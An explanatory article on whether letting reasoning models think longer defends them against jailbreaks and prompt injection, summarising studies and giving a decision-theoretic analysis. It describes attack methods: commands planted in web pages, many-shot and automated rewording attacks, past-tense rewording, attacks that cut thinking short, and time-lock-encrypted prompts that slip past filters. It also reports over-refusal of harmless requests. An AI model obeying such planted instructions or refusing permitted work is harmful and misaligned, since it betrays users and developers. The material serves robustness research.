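# Attacks that more reasoning compute does little to stop

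## What does it mean to protect a model by letting it think longer?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. It can spend more or less computation on each request, and spending more can serve as a defence, because a model that thinks longer about a suspicious input often notices a trick it would otherwise miss. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported that many attacks on two of the company's reasoning models almost always failed once the models had thought for long enough. Other attacks succeeded about as often no matter how long the models thought. Those attacks work because the model lacks something that computation alone does not supply, such as a clear rule or accurate information about who is asking.

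### How a model comes to think longer

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) divides a reasoning model's work into two stages. In the reasoning stage, the model produces tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, from the input and its own reasoning so far. In the response stage, it writes the answer using both the input and the finished reasoning. The text produced in the first stage is called the reasoning trace, and many companies hide it from users. The computation used to produce it is called reasoning compute, inference-time compute or test-time compute. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a request uses anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which customers pay for but cannot read.

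AI developers usually let customers choose a level of effort. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. An effort level influences how much a model thinks but doesn't fix the amount. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance, with the model deciding for each request whether to think and how much. At the lowest of five levels, the model may skip thinking on simple tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Claude Fable 5.2 always thinks and rejects any request that sets a fixed number of thinking tokens.

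More effort takes more time and money. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running language models, reports that the average score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model, on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting went from 25 to 100. The model wrote roughly 2.5 times as many tokens at the higher setting. A developer who raises effort on every request for the sake of safety takes on that kind of added time and expense for honest requests too.

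Researchers often want tighter control than an effort level gives them, and many use budget forcing, a method from *s1* (2025). The experimenter sets a thinking budget in tokens. If the model reaches it, the software inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, and the model has to answer. If the model starts to end its thinking early, the software withholds that marker and adds the word "Wait", which usually makes the model continue reasoning. Asking for a certain length does not work, because these models cannot count tokens. Under five different stated limits, the *s1* model wrote between about 7,100 and 8,300 thinking tokens each time. Forcing reduced this to 1,024 at the tightest limit.

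### Policies, attacks and success rates

A safety policy, or specification, is the developer's written rules on what the model should and should not help with. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI meant one part of an earlier version, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason its models should refuse a request, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A policy can also be as short as a single line in the prompt that tells the model, for that one task, to disregard a certain block of text.

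Attackers try to get a response that breaks the policy. In a jailbreak, the user phrases a request to get help the model ought to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants commands in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the response the attacker wanted, as judged by a stated grader. The grader only has to check a number if the task is a sum, but Zaremba and colleagues found that even human evaluators often struggle to agree on whether advice is harmful.

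The number of tries matters as much as the grader. VentureBeat reported figures from the safety report that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, covering prompt injection against a system that operates a graphical interface with thinking switched on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries would be 1 − (1 − p)^n, which passes 99% by the 24th try when p = 0.178. The real rate was well below this even after 200 tries, which suggests that some targets resist nearly every attempt while others give way early. A success rate given without the number of tries is therefore a poor guide to how safe a system is against a patient attacker.

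### The experiment of January 2025

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. They varied how much the models thought and how much effort the attacker made, and measured how often the attack succeeded at each combination. They focused on tasks with one clear right answer, because ambiguities in real safety policies would have made the results hard to interpret.

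The main tasks were simple arithmetic and harder problems from a standard mathematics dataset. Each prompt contained a block of text between two tags and an instruction to ignore that text. The attacker could write anything in the block, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven, all of which are easy to check.

One attack, known as many-shot, filled the block with many worked examples in which the model did what the attacker wanted. In another, the attacker was a second language model that read a description of how each attempt had failed and tried again, up to 25 times. The attacks succeeded more often with more examples or more tries. But for any fixed length of many-shot attack, the success rate tended towards zero as the model thought longer.

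The attack success rate did not always fall steadily. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, for instance, success first rose with more thinking and only later dropped. OpenAI's web summary of the study, published under the same title, said this was likely because a model has to solve the problem before it can give an altered version of the solution. More thinking therefore helped the attacker until the model had thought long enough to recognize that it shouldn't comply.

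The web-page test was closer to real use. The researchers gave the model a factual question that is hard to answer from memory and a page that contained the answer, but they had added commands to the page telling the model to output a particular word instead. In most settings, more thinking reduced the attacker's success rate to zero. The researchers also tried a longer browsing session, with the planted commands in the last of several results, and the attacker's success rate approached zero once thinking passed a certain threshold.

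These results drew attention because the researchers had done no adversarial training, the standard defense, which trains a model on attacks. Adversarial training requires developers to guess which attacks will come, and Zaremba and colleagues liken the outcome to whack-a-mole. Letting a model think longer doesn't require guessing, and it also improves ordinary answers, whereas many defenses make a model worse at its normal work. Making models larger, by contrast, had done little to make them more robust.

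Thinking longer protects a model less when attackers optimise their input against the model's internals or hide the attack in an image. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) notes that altered images still fooled OpenAI's model 39% of the time at the greatest amount of thinking shown, down from 46%. The paper also found larger gains in models that already had some training against such attacks.

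OpenAI shut down both of the original models in 2025, o1-preview on 28 July and o1-mini on 27 October, according to its *Deprecations* page. The researchers in the original study did not explain exactly how they had lengthened the models' thinking. To fill this gap, Wu and colleagues ran budget forcing on 12 openly available models, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and found a similar pattern for planted instructions. QwQ-32B ignored such instructions about 35% of the time at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest. They saw hardly any change for plainly harmful requests.

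A newer test was less encouraging. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking language model against a series of OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6-Terra, and then used it on GPT-5.6-Terra at three effort levels. The tasks involved an AI agent doing coding, shopping and everyday errands. Between low and high effort, the attacker's success rate fell from 19.4% to 17.6% on a single try, and from 48.4% to 43.6% within ten tries. On the coding tasks, the single-try rate did not fall at all. These results don't contradict the 2025 finding, because an attacker trained against its target is much harder to resist than a fixed list of examples. But the drop to zero in 2025 is best read as a result about clear rules and particular attacks, and it does not establish that a current model at its highest setting is safe from prompt injection.

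### What thinking can and cannot supply

Zaremba and colleagues were careful about the limits of their claim. They list four conditions that a model must meet if it is to respond safely under attack:

1. The model can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from data, and more authoritative instructions from less authoritative ones.
2. A safety policy exists that sets out what is allowed and how to resolve conflicts.
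3. The model knows the policy, because it is in the prompt or because the model learned it in training.
4. The model can apply the policy to the case in front of it, including cases unlike anything in its training.

They claim that longer thinking helps with the fourth condition, and they call even that help incomplete. The first three lie outside their study.

The arithmetic tests show how much this matters. The experimenters marked the untrusted text with tags and wrote the rule into the prompt, so they had largely met the first three conditions before the model began to think. The model only had to apply a simple rule under pressure. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own gains, saying that their prompts explicitly told the models not to follow instructions inside the data, and that a larger reasoning budget made it easier for the models to recognise and follow that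 rule.

Extra thinking helps when a rule is clear but hard to apply. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies requests whose harmful purpose the model has to piece together from parts scattered through the input. On the shortest inputs, 72% of responses were safe at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Nearly all of the gain came from the first increase in effort, and some responses were still unsafe at high effort, even though the input contained everything the model needed.

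Zaremba and colleagues compare the arrangement to a legal system in which the policy is the law and the model is the judge who interprets and applies it. They tested whether the judge decides more reliably with more time when the law is already clear. They left the question of how to write a law without loopholes to other research, and noted that ambiguities in the law are often difficult even for humans.

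The comparison to a judge can be extended. A judge with a clear statute and unlimited time can still reach the wrong verdict if a witness lies or the decisive evidence never comes before the court. None of the four conditions concerns whether the information the model is given is true or complete, and none guarantees that the model will use the time available.

Four kinds of attack exploit these weaknesses:

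- Some requests fall where the safety policy does not clearly settle the matter. A user asks how burglars usually get past a common type of door lock, and the policy forbids help with break-ins but allows advice on home security. In the 2025 study an attacking program kept finding wordings in this grey area, and more thinking did little to stop it.
- Some attacks rest on a false premise, an untrue statement in the input that the model's reasoning takes as given. A user mentions that the doctor has doubled a patient's dose, and the model carefully plans a week of tablets around a change that no doctor made. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that misleading suggestions worked on all nine reasoning models they tested.
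- A think-less attack is an input designed to make the model cut its thinking short, much as an impatient customer hurries a clerk past the usual checks. Zaremba and colleagues built one that worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview.
- Some requests are harmful in a way that the text does not show. A user wants a polite email asking customers to confirm their delivery addresses, and the words would be the same whether the sender runs a shop or a scam.

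## Which failures can more computation fix, and which can it not?

A model may wrongly help an attacker because it overlooked something in its input or because it lacked a fact that the input never contained. A model that answered 42 in the 2025 arithmetic tests had overlooked a rule in its prompt, and longer thinking could have caught the mistake. A model that writes the delivery-address email for a scammer may miss nothing in its input, but it doesn't know who sent the request and can't find out by thinking longer about the words.

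Decision theory can define each kind of mistake exactly. Let X be everything the model can use: the request, the earlier conversation, the developer's instructions, and whatever training stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Let Y be 1 if helping would cause harm and 0 if it would not. The model either helps or refuses. Helping when Y is 1 incurs a loss M, for misuse. Refusing when Y is 0 incurs a loss R, because an honest user goes without help. Correct decisions incur no loss. The best rule based on X has the lowest average loss over all the requests the model receives.

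- A computation-limited failure is a wrong decision that the best rule based on X would not have made. The model had the information and didn't make full use of it.
- An information-limited failure is a wrong decision that the best rule based on X would also have made.

A model can always avoid a particular information-limited failure by refusing the request. But it would then also refuse honest users whose requests look the same, and it would do worse on average.

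### The lowest cost that any decision can reach

Let p be the probability that helping would cause harm, given the input x that the model sees. Helping has an expected cost of p × M, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, so helping has the lower expected cost only when p is below R / (R + M). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this kind of threshold for classifiers in general and pointed out that the best decision can go against the more probable answer. For example, a bank may be right to block a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

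Choosing the cheaper action for every input gives the lowest average cost that any rule can reach:

L* = E[ min( p(X) × M, (1 − p(X)) × R ) ]

Here E is the average over all inputs. No rule does better. If another rule helps with probability h on input x, its expected cost on x is h × pM + (1 − h) × (1 − p)R. This is a weighted average of the cost of helping and the cost of refusing, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. The same holds for every input, and therefore for the average. The lecture notes *Proof that the Bayes Decision Rule is Optimal* use the same input-by-input method for the simpler case in which every error counts equally.

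The argument covers reasoning models too. A reasoning model generates its trace from X and the randomness in token sampling, which is unrelated to whether the user means harm. However long the trace, the model helps with some probability h on each input, and the argument holds for every h. A model's average loss is therefore L* plus some excess. Better reasoning can reduce the excess, in principle to zero, but it can't reduce L*.

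### What thinking does to information

Information theory has a more general result, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the reasoning trace T depends on Y only through X, then

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X)

In words, a trace can't contain more information about whether a request is harmful than the input it came from.

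Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, applied the inequality to models that answer factual questions from memory. They treat longer thinking as repeated questioning of one fixed model, and prove that the final answer can contain no more information about the truth than the trained model already did. They then turn this into a limit on accuracy. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model has an amount of information I about the right one, the chance of error is at least 1 − (I + log 2) / log m. For a stranger's birthday, with 365 possible dates and no information, the error rate is at least 88% for any amount of thinking. (Blind guessing does worse than this minimum, with an error rate of 99.7%.)

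Thinking helps with many problems, even though the inequality seems to imply that it is useless. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) explain why in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, using the example of intercepted messages in code. By the standard measure, the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, because an observer with unlimited computation could decode them. But an observer with limited computation learns almost nothing from the messages until someone decodes them.

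Their alternative measure starts from a family V of predictors that the observer is able to use. The usable information in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V is the lowest average prediction error that any predictor in V can reach, and ∅ means that the predictor doesn't see X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only limited ones, decoding the messages raises the usable information from about zero to something substantial. So computation can create usable information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, this doesn't break the data-processing inequality, because processing adds nothing new and only makes the existing information easier to use.

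A reasoning trace can reveal a harmful purpose, much as decoding does. When the purpose is scattered across a long input, the model can put the pieces together in its trace and base its decision on a plain statement of the purpose. This is a likely reason more reasoning effort made models safer on such inputs.

### A million identical requests

Hypothetically, a million people send a model exactly the same words, and 1 in 1,000 of them is malicious. The model can't see anything that distinguishes one sender from another, so it has no clues to piece together. Helping an honest user is worth 1, and helping a malicious user is worth −500.

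| Rule | Honest users helped | Malicious users helped | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 999,000 | 1,000 | +499,000 |
| Refuse one request in ten at random | 899,100 | 900 | +449,100 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helping everyone gives 0.999 − 0.5 = +0.499 per request, which is the best available result, so the best rule serves all 1,000 malicious users however long the model thinks about each request. All 1,000 are information-limited failures. With M = 500 and R = 1, refusing is better only when p is above 1/501, and here p is 1/1,000. A model that refused 10% of requests at random would turn away 100 malicious users and 99,900 honest ones.

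The same lack of information leads to the opposite mistake when helping a malicious user does more harm. If that harm were 5,000, helping everyone would produce a net loss of about four million, so the best rule would refuse everyone, including all 999,000 honest users. Only a change in X, such as adding a reliable check on who is asking, would let the model do better in either case.

A wider choice of actions can also reduce the loss. Suppose the model can give a partial answer that is worth 0.8 to an honest user and does only 100 units of harm in malicious hands. Giving it to everyone yields 0.7992 − 0.1 = +0.699 per request, which is better than full help, even though the model has no more information than before. OpenAI has trained models in a similar way. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than the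 older o3 on dual-use requests, whose answers serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The two production models differ in many ways, but a controlled comparison of training methods also favoured the new approach on these requests.

The million-sender example is artificial, but harm often depends on facts outside the text. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored ChatGPT's replies in real health conversations twice, once in isolation and once using the health information that the user had revealed in earlier conversations. The replies looked markedly less safe the second time. Fitness and lifestyle coaching was among the safest topics when scored in isolation, but with the user's history added, its replies had 3.2 times the odds of falling into the high-risk band compared with general health information. These users meant no harm, but here too the text alone was not enough to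 judge whether a reply was safe.

### When harm has no definition, or thinking goes elsewhere

The calculation assumes that Y has a value. If the safety policy doesn't settle a request, as with the question about door locks, then p has no definite value and there is no best rule for the model to approach. Two graders who read the policy differently would assign different values of Y to the same answer and report different attack success rates. More reasoning can help a model work out what the policy implies, but when the policy doesn't settle the case, it only extends the argument for one reading.

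A model can also have all the information and plenty of budget, and still not spend the budget on considering harm. An attacker may have cut its thinking short, or the model may have made up its mind early. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that the openly available models it studied rarely changed their choice to refuse or comply after the first fifth of their thinking. By the definitions above, these failures are computation-limited, since better thinking about the same input would correct them. But a larger budget may not correct them, because it only sets how much the model may think and doesn't affect what it thinks about.

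### Facts stored in the weights

Models often store facts that they fail to produce on request. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the Wikipedia text that preceded it, and as known only if the model could answer several differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they could not recall 25–33%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

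A failure to recall a stored fact is therefore often computation-limited. When asked about storing two cleaning products together, a model might overlook the toxic gas they can form, but recall it after a little more reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning brought out answers that were otherwise almost unreachable. However, when a model invented facts while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

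Zhao and colleagues seem to contradict this. They tested 14 reasoning models on questions the models had to answer from memory, and for most of them more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with about the same accuracy. But they compared short thinking with long thinking, and they note that some thinking can still be better than none. Taken together, the two studies most likely mean that a moderate amount of thinking recovers most of what a model can recall, and that the gains then level off.

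Longer reasoning can even lead to more wrong answers. When Zhao and colleagues raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it gave many more wrong answers on one benchmark, and 95% of the new ones were on questions it had previously declined to answer. In one trace, the model went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of the date while inventing supporting details, though it had no new information.

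Recall doesn't help with the delivery-address email because, however much a model learned in training about how scams work, it couldn't have learned who is typing today's request.

### Asking a question or using a tool

When a model asks the user a question or runs a search, the answer or search result is added to the original input X, and the lowest possible loss may fall. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it now applies to the larger input. Zhao and colleagues accordingly restrict their theorem to thinking that uses no outside source.

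This makes some failures harder to classify. A model that guesses when one question would have settled the matter lacks the deciding fact but has a way to get it. The simplest approach is to count asking as one of the model's possible actions. Failing to ask when asking is worthwhile is then a computation-limited failure, because better thinking about what to do next could have corrected it. Such failures seem to be common. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise when a query is ambiguous but rarely ask the user to clarify it, and that they ask even less often when they also have retrieved documents.

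Asking the user a question helps only if honest and malicious users would answer differently. If the model asks a scammer whether an email is for a real shop, the scammer will say yes, just as a shopkeeper would, so the answer gives the model almost no information. A search is more useful when it reaches a source the attacker doesn't control.

### Harm that is too costly to find

Sometimes the evidence of harm is in the text, but finding it takes more work than the defender can do. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast filter can screen out the harmful prompts. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. In the classic puzzle, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division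 by the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra machines don't help. The person who made the puzzle can skip nearly all of the work because they know the two primes.

In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful instruction so that reading it requires solving a time-lock puzzle. A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random bits to pick its words, and the attacker replaces those bits with the encrypted material. Because the encrypted material also looks random, the prompt reads like an innocent one. The target model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, recovers the instruction and carries it out. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs for much less time than the model can't tell the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

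When a filter lets one of these prompts through, the failure is computation-limited. The prompt determines whether it is harmful, so a filter with unlimited computation could classify it without error. But the prompt contains almost no usable information for a fast filter, as Xu and colleagues define the term.

It is less clear how much this matters for real systems. Ball and colleagues proved that such models exist, but they acknowledge that the one they constructed may behave in a contrived way. It looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and obeys the instructions it finds, which no developer would want. The result also depends on the filter being much faster than the model. A reasoning model that judges the requests it receives isn't at the same disadvantage, because it has to solve the puzzle before it can follow the instruction, and it could check the instruction then. This is a reason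 to use reasoning compute in the model itself as well as in a small filter.

A companion theorem about filtering a model's answers is harder to get around. It covers outputs whose harm appears only when they take effect in the world, and it holds even for filters that run longer than the model. No feasible amount of reasoning would find the harm in such outputs, so the defender is no better off than if the information needed to detect it were missing.

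### How to tell which limit applies

An experimenter can find out which limit a model has reached by raising the amount of thinking while keeping the input fixed, and separately adding information while keeping the amount of thinking fixed.

| More thinking, same information | More information, same thinking | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors | Little change | Computation |
| Little change | Fewer errors | Information |
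| Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Both |
| Little change | Little change | Unclear: the policy may not settle the request, the model may not be thinking about the question, or the harm may be too costly to find |

Zhao and colleagues ran a test close to this with GPT-5 mini on questions about hard-to-find facts. Without a search tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy was unchanged and it gave more wrong answers. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Thinking alone doesn't explain the gain with search, because a model that works for longer can also run more searches. The unchanged accuracy without search is good evidence that the model had reached the limit of what it knew.

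Other experiments change the information a model receives. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) added facts about the user's circumstances to requests for health and financial advice. For the most vulnerable users, the safety score of Claude Sonnet 4's replies rose from 3 to almost 4 on a seven-point scale. That was still about a point below the score from graders who ignored the user's circumstances, so the added facts closed only part of the gap. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) tested models with thinking on and off while giving them helpful, irrelevant or misleading information. Thinking raised Qwen's accuracy by 9.9 points with no extra information, but by only 2 to 3 points with misleading information. A thinking budget that works well on clean inputs may therefore help much less on inputs an attacker has written.

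The added information has to be something the model could not have worked out for itself. If an experimenter summarises the harmful purpose of a long document at the top of the prompt, the model will probably make fewer errors, but the summary only saves it some reasoning. The failure would then look like a lack of information when the real limit was computation. Stating who the user is would be a fair test in the delivery-address case, because the request doesn't contain that fact.

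Rewording a request is an easier way to check whether more computation could fix a failure. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) keeps the underlying task fixed, varies whether the stated purpose is benign, unclear or malicious, and also rewords the unclear versions. Models often responded differently to two wordings of the same unclear request. If the two wordings contain the same information, the best rule would treat them alike, so this inconsistency suggests that models are still making errors that better thinking could remove.

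Experimenters also need to count both kinds of error: complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and with more thinking it refuses 90% and 20%. The attack success rate has halved, but the model has become more willing to refuse without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory measures this ability as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. In this example d′ is 2.12 both before and after.

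Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) found this pattern in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, which tested 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. All 13 were more willing to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, while the effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent. They tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results for those three are less certain. The study varied instructions rather than thinking, but the same measure would show whether thinking longer helps a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones or only makes it more cautious.

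A flat curve is weak evidence without the second test. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) put safety filters around a range of language models and gave the filters more and more compute. Harmful outputs became less common, then levelled off above zero for every model. The filters may have lacked some necessary fact, or they may have used their compute poorly, since several relied on simple rules such as keyword scores. Keywords also decided which outputs counted as harmful, so some of the remaining harm may have been measurement error.

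## Does more thinking help when the safety policy does not settle the request?

In the 2025 arithmetic tests, the rule was unambiguous, and the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the models thought for longer. Zaremba and colleagues also attacked the same two models with requests for real misuse, such as help with phishing emails. For these requests, the models had to apply OpenAI's content policies as learned in training, without seeing them in the prompt. When the attacker could reword its requests freely, the researchers found little evidence that longer thinking helped.

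### An attacker that rewords its requests

The requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of questions that a model should refuse. The researchers replaced the benchmark's own attack techniques with the automated attacker from the arithmetic tests, a smaller reasoning model with up to 25 tries. The attacker could use any strategy to get information relevant to the original question. A grading program judged the target model's answer against the original question, though the target had seen only the reworded one.

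The attacker succeeded within a few tries at every level of compute. It often began by removing the harmful purpose from the question. In one case, it turned a question about keeping a dangerous plan secret into a general question about online privacy. A good answer to the new question was still relevant to the old one, but the new question contained no sign of danger, and the researchers thought the policy called for answering it.

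A simpler kind of rewording changes only the tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed that models often refuse a harmful request but answer when asked how people did the same thing in the past. Zaremba and colleagues combined this rewording with the many-shot attack. The attack succeeded up to 25% of the time on past-tense requests and less than 5% of the time on the originals. At first glance, more thinking did not help.

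The researchers then read some of the answers and concluded that the task itself was ambiguous. One question asked how people had plagiarised academic work without getting caught. The model described copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation, and added that understanding these methods helps to prevent them. The grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in it.

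Andriushchenko and Flammarion had run into the same difficulty. They gave o1-mini up to 20 past-tense versions of each of 100 harmful requests. The measured success rate was 84% with GPT-4 as the grader, 77% with a keyword rule, and 50% with Llama 3 70B. They noted that not all of the answers counted as successes met the definition of a jailbreak in OpenAI's Model Spec. Many were dual-use and often less useful to an attacker, such as general advice on writing a certain kind of article instead of the article itself.

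### Tests in which more thinking did help

Two other tests in the OpenAI study also used harmful requests, and in both the models became harder to attack as they thought longer.

One test used 60 StrongREJECT questions and 35 jailbreak techniques that the researchers had collected from social media and research papers. They applied every technique to each question and averaged the grader's scores for the worst tenth of the answers, which is three or four out of 35. This imitates an attacker who already knows which techniques work best on each question. The models' scores improved almost steadily with more thinking.

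In the other test, forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of compute without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get answers that broke OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. At each level they continued until they had 20 prompts that worked. The researchers then tried each of these prompts at the other four levels.

| Compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
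|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

If every attempt had the same chance of success, these averages would imply a success rate of about 9% per attempt at the lowest level and 4% at the highest. With only 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by a fifth or more. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is probably real, but the three middle levels are too close to rank. Even at the highest level, the attackers found all 20 prompts they sought.

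### Why the results differ

The tests differ in what the attacker could change and in how the researchers counted a success. The test with known jailbreaks used only questions that broke OpenAI's content policies, combined with techniques that other people had already written. Most of these techniques disguise a forbidden request without making it permissible, so a model that recognizes the request can use the policy to decide how to respond. In the human test, expert judges decided whether an answer broke the policy, so a harmless answer to a harmless rewording did not count as a success. The automated attacker could change the request itself, and its grader checked only whether the answer was relevant to the original question.

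A simple formula shows how this produces a flat curve. Suppose that a share u of the attacker's requests falls where the policy does not settle the matter, and that the grader counts a share g of the answers to those requests as successes. The other requests clearly break the policy, and a model using compute c wrongly answers a share e(c) of them. The measured success rate is then

S(c) = (1 − u) × e(c) + u × g

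More thinking lowers e(c), so it can remove the first term, but it does not affect the second. With a fixed list of forbidden requests, u is small and the curve falls nearly to zero. An attacker that learns from its failures moves more of its requests into the unsettled area, so u approaches 1 and the curve flattens at g. If g were 0.5 and the tries were independent, the attacker would then succeed at least once in five tries 97% of the time, at any level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues did not measure u or g, so the formula only illustrates how the two curves could differ.

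One comparison they ran supports this explanation. They gave the automated attacker a set of Model Spec rules that they considered unambiguous and told it which one to break each time. Its success rate on these rules fell as the models thought longer. The attacker and the models were the same as before, so the kind of rule is the most obvious difference.

### The same split in open models

Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast in the 12 open models they tested. For harmful requests they used SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of unsafe request, and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer was a refusal. The refusal rate hardly changed with the reasoning budget. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every budget.

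The models that improved against planted instructions also became better at keeping a secret. When an attacker tried to make QwQ-32B reveal a secret phrase in its prompt, the model kept the secret about 60% of the time at the smallest reasoning budget and 80% at the largest. In both tests the prompt stated what the model must not do, whereas in the harmful-request test the model had to rely on whatever policy it had learned in training. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning does little to guide decisions about harmful requests because such requests are inherently ambiguous, but they offer this only as "one plausible interpretation".

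*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026), which also uses SORRY-Bench, reports that one of the benchmark's requests is for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The benchmark treats refusal as the right response, but many developers would want their model to write the post. Some of the 30% of requests that Qwen3-8B did not refuse may be of this kind, and a model that thought carefully about them would have no reason to change its answer.

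Longer thinking can also do harm when the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues found that, on harmful requests, the share of reasoning traces free of unsafe content fell by 20 to 40 points as the reasoning budget grew. Each additional token gives the model another chance to write something harmful, and a user who can read the trace may find harmful content that the final answer leaves out. Hiding the trace reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In a public contest, attackers got each of OpenAI's two early reasoning models to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

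### Why thinking cannot choose between two permitted readings

In the earlier example, a user asks how burglars get past a common door lock, and the policy forbids help with break-ins but allows advice on home security. By thinking longer, a model can work out what an answer would contain, who usually asks such questions, and what each clause implies. It may conclude that both clauses apply. If the policy has no rule for which clause takes priority, more reasoning about its text won't produce one. The model will still answer or refuse, but its training or the wording of the question will determine which.

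*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), a study of how people apply safety guidelines when they label data, argues that clarifying an ambiguous policy often requires a choice about values. It adds that what looks like loose wording may hide a disagreement about what the rule should be.

More thinking does help when a policy is merely hard to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation and a written policy and asked which rules the conversation broke. Raising GPT-5.5's effort setting from low to "xhigh" made little difference when each rule stood alone. It added 5.5 points to the model's score when rules had exceptions and conditions that affected one another, and 14.5 points when the whole policy used invented concepts that the model had never seen. Human experts checked a sample of the cases and removed any they found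 ambiguous, so most of the remaining cases probably had a right answer.

More reasoning also helps when a model has to piece together harm from a long input. Here too, the input determines the right answer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* reports that the share of safe responses on 64,000-token inputs rose from 12% to 40% to 63% as reasoning effort increased over three levels.

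It therefore matters how often a real policy leaves a question open. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, studied the version of OpenAI's Model Spec that was public at the time. They used AI models to write more than 410,000 requests, each setting two reasonable values against each other, such as completing a business task and being honest about its risks. They collected answers from 12 models, five of them OpenAI's.

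To check the OpenAI answers, the researchers gave three judge models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full text of the Model Spec and asked each whether an answer complied. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem with 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means the judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 means they always agree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues read the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the text and few from oversights.

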